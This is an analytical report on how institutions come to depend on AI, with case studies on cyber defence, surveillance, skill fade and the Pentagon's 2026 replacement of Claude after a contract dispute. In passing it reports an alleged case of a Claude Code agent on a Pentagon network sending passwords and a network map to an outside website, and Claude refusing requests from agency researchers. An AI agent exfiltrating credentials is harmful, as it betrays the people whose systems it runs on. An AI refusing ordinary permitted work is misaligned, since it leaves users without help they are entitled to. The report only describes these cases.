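For now, an institution that lost access to the best bug-finding model would lose less than one would expect from the totals, because people are still working through what the models found months ago. This may not last. Anthropic also sells a tool that proposes fixes, and companies used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They were repairing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers. If AI takes over both finding and fixing bugs, institutions will have less of a human process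 to fall back on.

### Do attackers with AI leave defenders any choice?

The case for saying that defenders can no longer do without AI runs roughly like this:

1. Attackers have, or will soon have, AI that finds and exploits vulnerabilities much faster than people can.
2. A defender is safe only if someone finds and fixes those vulnerabilities first.
3. People without AI are too slow to do that.
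4. So defenders cannot be safe without AI.

The first premise is well supported. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulations, one of which takes 32 steps. Keeping such models from the public may not help for long. According to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, Australia's signals intelligence agency warned that cheap open-weight models can reproduce many of the Mythos discoveries, and that it is no longer safe to assume attackers are many months behind.

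The third premise is plausible as well, but the "someone" in the second need not be the institution under attack. Mozilla searches for flaws in the browser a hospital uses, and the hospital would still receive the repaired version if it had banned AI from its own offices. Much of the dependence on AI therefore falls on the companies and volunteers who write software, and everyone else depends on them, as before.

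The second premise is also too strong because attackers can't use a flaw they can't reach. An institution can stop them reaching it with several measures that need no AI:

- It can install patches promptly. A good part of those 43 days goes on testing, approvals and waiting for a night when the system can be off, and automatic updates shorten all of that. Speed matters more than it used to, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the patch repaired.
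- It can separate networks, so that an intruder who gets into the office computers can't reach the machines that run the power station. This is strong protection but not perfect. The Stuxnet worm, which came to light in 2010, reached Iranian centrifuges whose control computers had no internet connection, probably on USB sticks.
- It can run less software, retire old systems that nobody supports, and require a second proof of identity besides a password.

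Software makers can also remove whole classes of flaws. About two thirds of the vulnerabilities listed individually in the public catalogue entries on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes where it shouldn't. Memory errors may make up a smaller share of all flaws, because the tools that check AI findings are particularly good at detecting them. Some programming languages prevent nearly all of these errors. Google reported in 2024 that they had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, after its engineers started writing most new code in such languages. AI would have much less to find in software built this way.

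Governments still recommend these measures. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told business leaders to expose fewer systems, patch faster, replace old equipment and rehearse for break-ins, and added that none of this advice was new. They also said that defenders must use AI because attackers do. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that until 2027 AI would mostly improve existing methods of attack rather than create new ones. If that is right, existing defences should still work, though the forecast came before Mythos.

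All this takes time that institutions may not have. Weak passwords and badly set permissions are among the easiest computing faults to correct, yet Verizon found that when an organisation's outside suppliers had them, fixing half of the problems took almost eight months.

AI is harder to replace once an attacker is inside. Analysts could go back to working through alerts one by one, but an automated attacker may finish before they get through the first page of alerts. This work also depends on the attack triggering alerts. When AISI let AI agents probe a copy of its own cloud systems, one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity. According to Futurescot, a Scottish technology news site, the NCSC hopes that AI agents will eventually detect and contain break-ins at machine speed.

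People can still respond very fast without AI by disconnecting systems, but this can be ruinously expensive. After a cyberattack in April 2025, the British retailer Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks, and it expected the attack to cost about £300 million in profit. A retailer can survive that, but a hospital or an air force may not be able to go that long without its systems.

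An ordinary institution with up-to-date software and a well-divided network could probably manage without AI of its own, at some extra risk. One with thousands of old, connected systems and determined enemies would be in serious trouble, and would need years to update those systems and divide its network.

### Too much to watch

The main difficulty in surveillance is volume. Suppose a city has 1,000 cameras and one person can watch 16 screens at once, which is a generous assumption. The city would need 63 people watching at any moment, or about 190 to cover three shifts. It could hire that many, but they couldn't compare each passing face with thousands of photographs of wanted people.

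London's Metropolitan Police uses AI to check passers-by against a watchlist. Cameras, usually on a parked van, scan their faces, and officers stop people whom the software matches to the list. The force's annual report on live facial recognition records 203 deployments in the year to September 2025, with more than three million faces scanned (about 15,000 per deployment), 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests. The police counted ten false alerts, but they cannot count the wanted people who walked past without setting one off.

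Before the vans, officers memorised photographs and studied recordings after a crime. They still do both and could rely on them again. London's police would lose the arrests they could not have made another way, but they would carry on. Most of the replacement loss would be Q, the lasting drop in quality.

Military intelligence has moved further from human review. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco's study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pick out targets from satellite images and other data. The corps estimated that about 20 people using the software could match a targeting cell that had employed some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison somewhat overstates the software's advantage, because the corps did much of this work in exercises and the earlier cell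 was fighting a war. Even if the true ratio were ten to one, an army that lost the software would have to find and train about 200 analysts.

Governments have sometimes recruited enough people to carry out mass surveillance by hand. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and even more informers, in a country of 16 million. So a state can do this if it is willing to employ a sizeable part of its population. Without AI, most institutions would watch less. Their analysts would decide in advance which phone calls or which hundred square kilometres mattered, and examine only those. Analysts worked this way for most of the last century, and as a result they missed things happening where nobody had thought to look.

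### The fence around Gaza

On 7 October 2023, the machines guarding Israel's border with Gaza stopped working, and too few soldiers were there to back them up. The new barrier around Gaza, finished in late 2021, had a high fence, an underground wall, radar, cameras, and towers with machine guns that soldiers fired by remote control. Little of this was AI in the present sense, but it did the job that people now propose for AI, letting a small number of soldiers in control rooms watch and defend a long border.

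Hamas attacked the equipment first. Ronen Bergman and Patrick Kingsley of the *New York Times*, citing Israeli security officials, reported three days later that drones had dropped explosives on the communication towers that carried signals from the cameras and guns. The screens went dark, and the gunners could no longer fire. The attackers then used bulldozers and explosives to open the fence in dozens of places.

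The Israeli military published the main findings of its inquiries into the October 7, 2023 attack in February 2025. More than 5,000 people crossed from Gaza that day, and for several hours the attackers overran the division responsible for the border. The army had prepared for a raid by dozens of men at a few points and counted on intelligence to warn of anything larger. Few troops were on the border that Saturday, a holiday. At the Nahal Oz base, where unarmed soldiers watched the camera feeds, the attackers killed 53 soldiers and took ten more to Gaza. The attack killed about 1,200 people in Israel, most of them civilians.

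The equipment worked as its designers intended until somebody broke it. Rulers who worry about treacherous guards may forget that a loyal guard can also be knocked out, which leaves them just as exposed. The army brought in enough soldiers to retake the area over the next few days, so T was short, but the harm in those first hours was enormous. A fallback (a means of protection kept ready in case the main one fails) is of little use against a surprise attack if it is several hours' drive away.

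The technology was not solely to blame. Soldiers who watched the border had reported unusual Hamas training in the preceding months, and Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for a large attack more than a year before. Senior officers did not believe that Hamas intended to carry it out. Given that belief, they might have posted just as few troops without any cameras. But trust in the barrier probably made commanders worry less about how many soldiers were behind it.

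Robots are still a long way from replacing human patrols in some places. New York's police put a wheeled security robot in the Times Square subway station in September 2023, sent officers to accompany it, and retired it within five months. Defending against drones is the more pressing case. Ukraine's air force said that Russia launched 810 drones and decoys in one night in September 2025, and that it stopped 747 of them. Ukraine used aircraft, missiles, jamming, interceptor drones and crews firing machine guns from trucks. Some of the interceptor drones could steer themselves as they closed in on a target, but the defense still depended mostly on people, and on a great many of them.

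People can't guard against an attack that comes with only seconds of warning. Since about 1980 the US Navy has fitted ships with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect an incoming missile and fire without waiting for an order. A crew that distrusted Phalanx could switch it off, but no sailor could do its job, so the crew depends entirely on automation against that one threat.

### How a fallback disappears

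In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the computers that controlled the grid. The power companies restored it within about six hours by sending workers to the substations to close the switches by hand. Having old equipment and staff who knew how to use it helped them recover quickly. Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway, who analysed the attack for the SANS Institute, a security training body, warned in 2016 that more automated grids elsewhere might take longer to recover.

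An institution can lose that kind of reserve without deciding to, by no longer paying for it. In May 2025 the security company CrowdStrike announced that it would cut about 500 jobs, 5% of its staff, and its chief executive said that AI was reducing the need to hire. Each cut can make sense by itself, since the software is doing the work. But an institution that later wants to remove the software has to find those people again, possibly while its competitors are looking for them too.

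The people who stay may get worse at the job. The best measurements of this come from outside security. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months after. All 19 doctors were very experienced. The study didn't assign doctors at random, and they were busier in the second period, so AI may not account for the whole drop, but if it accounts for even half, skill can fade within months.

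Some skills fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and turned off the automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft quite well, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were and working out what to do next. A security analyst's work consists almost entirely of mental tasks like these.

Newcomers may never learn the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The experiment covered a single short session, and participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code. Still, an institution that trains its analysts with AI assistants for ten years could end up with nobody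 who knows the manual method.

These losses can be reversed if institutions practice the lost skills. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in navigating by the stars in the late 1990s, because satellites had made it seem pointless, and brought it back in 2015, partly because it feared an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. The Navy could do this because it still had books and a few instructors. An institution can do the same for security by running some shifts without AI and measuring what its staff miss. It will catch fewer intruders on those shifts, which gives managers a reason to keep postponing them.

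### Fewer people to trust

Some people expect AI to make institutions safer from their own guards. *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that most organisations have to trust their staff with far more access than is wise, because closer control would take too much labour. With cheap AI labour, a model could check every command an employee types, block the alarming ones and send them to a colleague for review. AI could also write the long, tedious lists of permissions that limit each program to what it needs, which few organisations outside the military bother with now.

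The essay's boldest proposal is to take powers away from staff altogether. A system administrator would describe in English what needed doing, and an AI would run the commands. The US National Security Agency had a similar idea after Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator's access, leaked its secrets in 2013. Its director said he would replace about 90% of the agency's system administrators with automation.

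Readers of the essay raised the practical objections that many organisations don't record enough of what happens on their networks for an AI to monitor, and that staff resist changes that slow them down. One commenter argued that a security system with great powers becomes the most valuable target, since an intruder who could manipulate it might erase his tracks and have innocent employees blamed. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, make a related point based on the study of disloyal staff. They define an insider as someone who betrays trust by misusing legitimate access, and this definition can also cover an AI. An AI needn't be malicious to do harm, since an outsider might be directing it.

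The essay explicitly assumes that the AI can be trusted, and on that assumption its case is strong. A model that checks every command would catch much that a tired supervisor misses, and the institution would depend less on the honesty of any one employee. But the institution would then rely on a single system that all its guards work through, instead of on many guards who could watch one another. If it later came to distrust that system, it would have to return the old powers to administrators who might not have run commands themselves for years.

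## What happened when the Pentagon set out to replace Claude?

On 27 February 2026, the US government ordered the Defense Department to remove Claude, the AI model that its classified systems relied on. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The department aimed to replace Claude with other companies' models within six months, and never tried to do without AI. By its own account, it finished in a little over seven months. Court records and interviews with people who worked on the change show fairly well which parts were easy, but they conflict on when Claude was actually removed.

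### How Claude got in

American intelligence and defence agencies started using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of two lawsuits that Anthropic later brought. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work. In March 2025, military users began receiving Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. That July, the Pentagon and Anthropic signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

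Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, according to a Reuters report that Air Force Times ran early in the phase-out. For a time it was the only one. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". He called this a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute with Anthropic.

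Anthropic had less control over these models than a supplier usually has. It delivered them, and the department or a contractor deployed them. Anthropic could not see what users asked, alter a model already in use or shut it down. Its usage policy applied by contract, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. The policy let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The policy had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision.

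### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new platform that gives the department's staff commercial models for unclassified work. The department asked for a contract that would permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December until early March. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include wording similar to "all lawful uses".

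The department argued that the president and the officials under him decide how the armed forces operate, and that the law already limits what they may do. Thubron's *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label* quotes an official who said that no vendor could "insert itself into the chain of command". Michael had two incidents in mind. He said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it could call the company for an exception to one of the limits, which would be impractical during a battle. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a software contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says that media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

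Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake would do. It also argued that a promise to stay within the law would not protect people very well from surveillance, because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Amodei said military decisions belonged to the department and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

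The two sides have not agreed on what the terms forbade. Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). RedState, a conservative site that broadly welcomed the government's later court victory, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had permitted. Michael may have been thinking of the company's commercial terms, which are stricter than those it gave the department.

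A customer who dislikes a supplier's conditions can buy elsewhere, but at first the department had no other supplier on its classified networks. Two clauses that would have been a nuisance from one of five suppliers were therefore closer to a veto. At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and said that many other vendors would never hold any veto power over the department.

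Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Lin later treated the second threat as a sign that the government was not really afraid of Anthropic, since the Act would have classed the company as essential to national security. But Julianus needed the Praetorians and also had good reason to fear them, so the two threats could both have been sincere. The threats are much harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because a company forced to hand over its product has more reason to tamper with it.

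### Dismissal with six months' notice

Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

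In the terms of Emerson's theory of dependence, that last order went well beyond replacing a guard and tried to cut the guard off from its other customers. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic, but the company told the court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if federal agencies and defence contractors all had to leave.

On 3 March Hegseth formalized the designation under two separate laws. The label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. Later that week the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until about the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. Michael and Amodei were still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when Michael sent new contract language and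 wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

The Pentagon found other suppliers very quickly. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break, and the department announced agreements with a larger group of companies in May. News reports differ on the size of that group, but a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline lists Google, xAI and OpenAI among the firms that signed contracts during the legal fight.

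### The quick parts and the slow parts

Several civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on 27 February, and Treasury staff had lost access to it by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", around the time it announced that it would disable Claude. One contractor switched its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. An agency can switch models quickly if its staff mainly type questions into a chat window, because they can do the same with another chatbot.

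Installing a different model on a military network is more work, but the department already had a procedure for it. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it. Another company's model could go through similar tests. Even so, the department was still trying out models from OpenAI, Google and xAI across its classified systems in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

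The estimates for official approval were much longer. One contractor told Reuters that recertifying systems built on Anthropic's products could take months. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. If the department's account is right, the whole migration took about seven months. Saunders may have been too pessimistic, or he may have meant entirely new systems, whereas the department was changing one component. Vincent describes the migration as fast-tracked, which suggests that officials also shortened the usual procedure. If they did, they may have saved some of that time by reducing testing.

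Replacing Claude in Maven, a Palantir system, required rebuilding as well as approval. Claude helped analysts who use Maven pick out possible targets and write one-page briefs for senior officers. Two people who knew the system told Reuters that it relied on many prompts (written instructions for a model) and workflows (chains of automated tasks). Palantir had built these with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The company would have to connect another model and then rewrite parts of its own software.

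Ordinary users also stood to lose tools they had built. Developers had made agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, to search large amounts of data. Some staff fell back on searching datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. The official who described this change thought it was wasteful.

Reluctance to switch slowed the work further. An IT contractor said that the department's career technicians hated the order because they had only just got military users comfortable with AI. Some staff delayed because they were still building workflows with Claude. Others were betting on a settlement. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in case the two sides settled before the deadline. That was a reasonable bet in March, when Michael himself wrote that a deal was close. Contractors also had to choose between moving quickly to another supplier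 and leaving in a way that would let them come back. Nearly all these sources were anonymous, and most of them liked Claude, so they may have made the change sound harder than it was.

| Part of the change | How long it took, or was expected to take | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Signing another supplier | Hours for OpenAI; more agreements in May | Press reports, the department |
| Testing rival models for classified use | Still going on in June | Tech Times |
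| Certifying a replacement | "Months" | A contractor, to Reuters |
| Certifying a new system in place of an old one | 12 to 18 months | Joe Saunders, RunSafe Security |
| Moving all classified work | About 90% done by 10 September | Emil Michael |
| Ending all use | By 5 October, five weeks or so late | A department official |

The department escaped most of the danger that worried the emperors, because it kept using Claude until the replacements were ready. The military used Claude in the war with Iran after dismissing Anthropic. In the replacement loss, this keeps T, the time without protection, close to zero, and most of the loss falls under S, the money and labour of switching. An emperor who gave the Praetorians six months' notice would probably have been killed within a week, but Anthropic could not turn off models that the department already held, and Trump had threatened it with criminal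 consequences if it did not help with the transition. Anthropic did complain in court that the department was requiring it to keep supplying Claude while calling it a security risk and forbidding contractors to use it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Had Claude really gone?

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved. He said all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October a department official told the BBC that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

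The official was answering the BBC, which had asked because several people, including former defence officials and contractors, had said that Claude was still in wide use. They said that the department had been using it the week before in research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran, and that it was still embedded in Maven.

A tenth of the classified work was still on Claude in the second week of September, by Michael's own figures, so some use could easily have continued until the end of the month. The two accounts conflict over Maven. Perhaps Palantir had made other models the normal choice and left Claude available to some users, in which case both accounts were partly true. Some of the BBC's sources may also have had outdated information, since not all of them still worked in government. Michael was a party to the dispute and told the same reporters that the transition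 had "been great", so he had a reason to describe it as nearly finished. The BBC's account deserves somewhat more weight on whether Claude was still in use at all, because several people gave it and the department did not deny it. Nobody has published a record that would settle the question about Maven, such as a log of which model answered each request.

The department's later statements were also less sweeping. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude, he said it was not using the model for "war activities", supply chain work or the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer did not rule out other uses. The National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had reportedly begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring.

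Even an honest official might not know about every copy. *WIRED* reported in October that a contractor for Accenture, a consulting firm, had connected a personal Claude Code account to an unclassified Pentagon network. According to International Business Times UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, the agent ran there for about two months and seems to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says that an independent investigation found no merit in the allegations. The article doesn't date those two months, so this may have happened before the ban. If the allegations are true, though, they show that a model can still be on the network after it is removed from the official list.

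### Are the replacements any good?

Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. The contractor who spoke to Reuters in the spring had said that Claude was the best and Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both may have been right, because OpenAI and xAI released new models in between. If Maven was still running a version of Claude from before the dispute, its users were also comparing a new model with an old one. Neither man offered a test of several current models on the same tasks.

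An official told Vincent anonymously that tasks that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, whose users could not build agents, connect the model to their email or let other programs call it. ChatGPT at home would probably have been much faster than GenAI.mil too.

So there is little evidence that the department's models are permanently worse, and Q, the lasting loss of quality, could be negative. People also had to abandon agents and workflows, which is a more definite loss, though a temporary one if they rebuild them.

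### Two laws, two courts

Neither court could make the department keep Claude. When Judge Lin suspended the government's orders in March, she said the department was free to switch to other AI suppliers. The lawsuits were about whether the department could also declare Anthropic a danger and keep its products out of contractors' work.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. One of the two laws Hegseth relied on defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The government's reasons came from a four-page memo in which Michael had warned of hidden backdoors and of models being switched off during a war. By August the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could access models already in use, and had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other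 opaque AI model. Its only remaining reason was that it did not trust Anthropic, and Lin concluded that this distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had not given it a proper chance to respond first.

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the government under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The 2018 law applies to "any person" who may manipulate a technology so as to disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by deliberately training it to refuse some requests, which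 made the risk a "certainty" even if the company acted with "noble intentions". The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 law required malice, as the first law does.

The majority cited occasions when Claude or Anthropic had obstructed the government. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) mentions that Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic claimed a possible military operation would break its terms. The court accepted that people could die if a model refused to cooperate in combat. Both incidents look like weaker evidence in Judge Lin's account. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem once it knew. She found no evidence of why the executive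 had asked about the military operation, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to it.

The court's argument about updates is more persuasive. In April the D.C. Circuit had asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. The government no longer disputed that the company could do so only before delivery. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority found influence before delivery was enough, because the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. A department that wants next year's model depends on whoever trains it. It can test each model before use, as Lin stressed, but tests catch everyday refusals more easily than behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

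But this reasoning applies to every supplier, since OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their models, teach them to refuse some requests and replace them with new versions. Anthropic made a similar complaint on 13 October, when it asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes the company's argument that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government can reply that Anthropic was the one that turned down a contract term the government considered essential. The majority reasoned similarly on the free speech claim, finding that the department had removed Anthropic over the contract, not its opinions. That finding is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's announcement, in which he accused the company of arrogance and "corporate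 virtue-signaling", although he also complained in the same post about its terms of service.

The government asked the D.C. Circuit on 18 November not to rehear Anthropic's case, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. A victory for Anthropic would let defence contractors use Claude again, but the Pentagon could still decline to buy it.

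### What the department still depends on

By September, the department's staff were using ChatGPT and Grok for work that Claude used to do. Michael wanted several models available at once because the best one changes so often.

The department has also gone from one AI supplier on its classified networks to several. This is probably the most useful result of the dispute, and the department could have achieved it without one. If OpenAI now sets a condition that Hegseth dislikes, he can use another supplier, at least for tasks where another model is already installed and approved. The new suppliers still decide what goes into the next version of their models, as Anthropic did.

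The department replaced Claude but kept Palantir, the integrator through which it used the model. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the department and other security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion, and nobody proposed taking the software away from the company during the phase-out. The change may even have strengthened Palantir's position, because it now knows how to fit several models into Maven and the department's own staff may not. In September Defense One, the news site that published Croxton's report, ran an article headlined "Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app".

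The department also did not become less dependent on AI in general. In April, the appeals judges declined to suspend the designation and wrote that they were reluctant to manage how the department obtained "vital AI technology" during a war. The people who went back to Excel were waiting for another model. One official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that the office had a new rule requiring staff to run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

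## Why is an AI model hard to remove once other systems are built around it?

The Pentagon says it took about seven months to move off Claude, although it had found another supplier within hours. Economists explained long ago why customers get stuck like this, and since 2025 software engineers have measured some of what breaks when one model replaces another.

### Lock-in and specialised investment

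Farrell and Klemperer (2007) explain in their survey *Coordination and Lock-In* that when products are incompatible, switching costs tie customers to their early choices, and they may stay even after another supplier becomes more efficient. Suppose a rival system would save an agency $6 million over three years, but switching to it would cost $8 million. The agency would stay with its current system, although it would choose the rival if it were starting afresh. It would switch only if it also expected staying to cause more than $2 million of harm.

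Suppliers know that customers will find it costly to switch, so they compete hard for new ones with introductory offers and charge more later. In the simplest model, serving a customer for one period costs the supplier c, and switching costs the customer s. Competing suppliers charge c − s in the first period and c + s in the second, once the customer is tied to them. The customer pays 2c in total, the same as if switching were free. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year of their chatbots for $1, which looks like such an offer, though the companies may also have wanted the publicity. An early discount can make up for high prices later, but it doesn't make it easier to leave a supplier the customer distrusts.

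In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Oliver Williamson described how a customer who starts with many possible suppliers ends up with one. Once a firm wins the contract, it and the customer train staff and build equipment that would be worth much less if they worked with anyone else, so the other bidders no longer compete on equal terms at renewal. Williamson called this the "fundamental transformation".

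Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) showed how to measure the danger in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. In their example, a printer installs a press for a publisher who pays $5,500 a day, just enough for the printer to break even. The next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its payment almost to $3,500, and the printer will still do better to accept than to leave. The printer therefore stands to lose up to $2,000 a day by having invested in one customer.

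With AI, the customer is usually in the printer's position. The supplier can sell the same model to anyone, while the customer owns prompts, connections and stored records that it made with that model in mind. If all of these worked equally well with another model, the customer would lose none of that work by switching. Researchers can test how well they transfer by moving them to another model and seeing what breaks.

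### Prompts

Programmers usually write prompts by trial and error, and end up fitting them to one model. In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched for the best prompt for each of several models, then swapped the prompts between models. One test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. OpenAI's o3 scored 98.37% with its own best prompt and 92.27% with the best prompt for an older model, GPT-4o, a difference of about ten tasks. Llama-3.1-70B, a weaker model, fell from 79.47% to 68.70% with GPT-5's prompt, while GPT-5 lost only 2.4 percentage points with Llama's prompt.

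These gaps probably overstate the problem for someone replacing a model. Wang and colleagues were introducing a tool for converting prompts, so they had some reason to look for large losses. They also compared each result with the best the new model could do. An institution mainly wants to know whether the new model will do as well as the old one, and o3 may still beat GPT-4o when both use a prompt written for GPT-4o.

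Other experiments found smaller effects, and some found gains. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), four models gained an average of 3.5 points from prompts tuned for them and 1.3 points from prompts tuned for one of the others. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports an average loss of 1.4% from borrowed prompts on a test of logical inference. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), borrowed prompts helped in 31 of 49 pairings on chess puzzles and hurt in 16. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) found that prompts developed on one small model mostly helped three others.

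Companies that had to change models in working products give more practical evidence. Tursio sells a search tool that turns ordinary questions into database queries. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reported that Tursio's prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, the model the tool was built on, but passed 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models sometimes invented column names, and GPT-4.5-preview sometimes produced output that Tursio's software couldn't read. After the company rewrote the prompts, GPT-4.1 passed all the tests.

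Verint, which makes software for call centres, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers 5.3 million questions a month. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) found that the old prompt worked surprisingly well on other models, and that none of their rewrites was clearly better. Verint mainly chose Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which answered more questions correctly than Claude 3 Haiku. But two of OpenAI's open-weight models were ruled out early because they couldn't reliably follow the format the rest of the service required.

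Both companies had trouble with format. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* describes the same pattern, in which instructions about meaning carry over reliably to a new model but rules about layout need adapting. Automatic translation of the prompts matched the work of human experts with 97% less manual effort. Prompts alone therefore shouldn't keep an institution with a supplier for long.

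### Tools and agents

An agent needs more than a prompt. A program called a harness gives the model its tools, reports errors back to it and decides when it should stop. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four harnesses that accept models from different suppliers. One of their tests used 63 hard command-line tasks from a collection called Terminal-Bench 4. Two of the models solved this many:

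| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |

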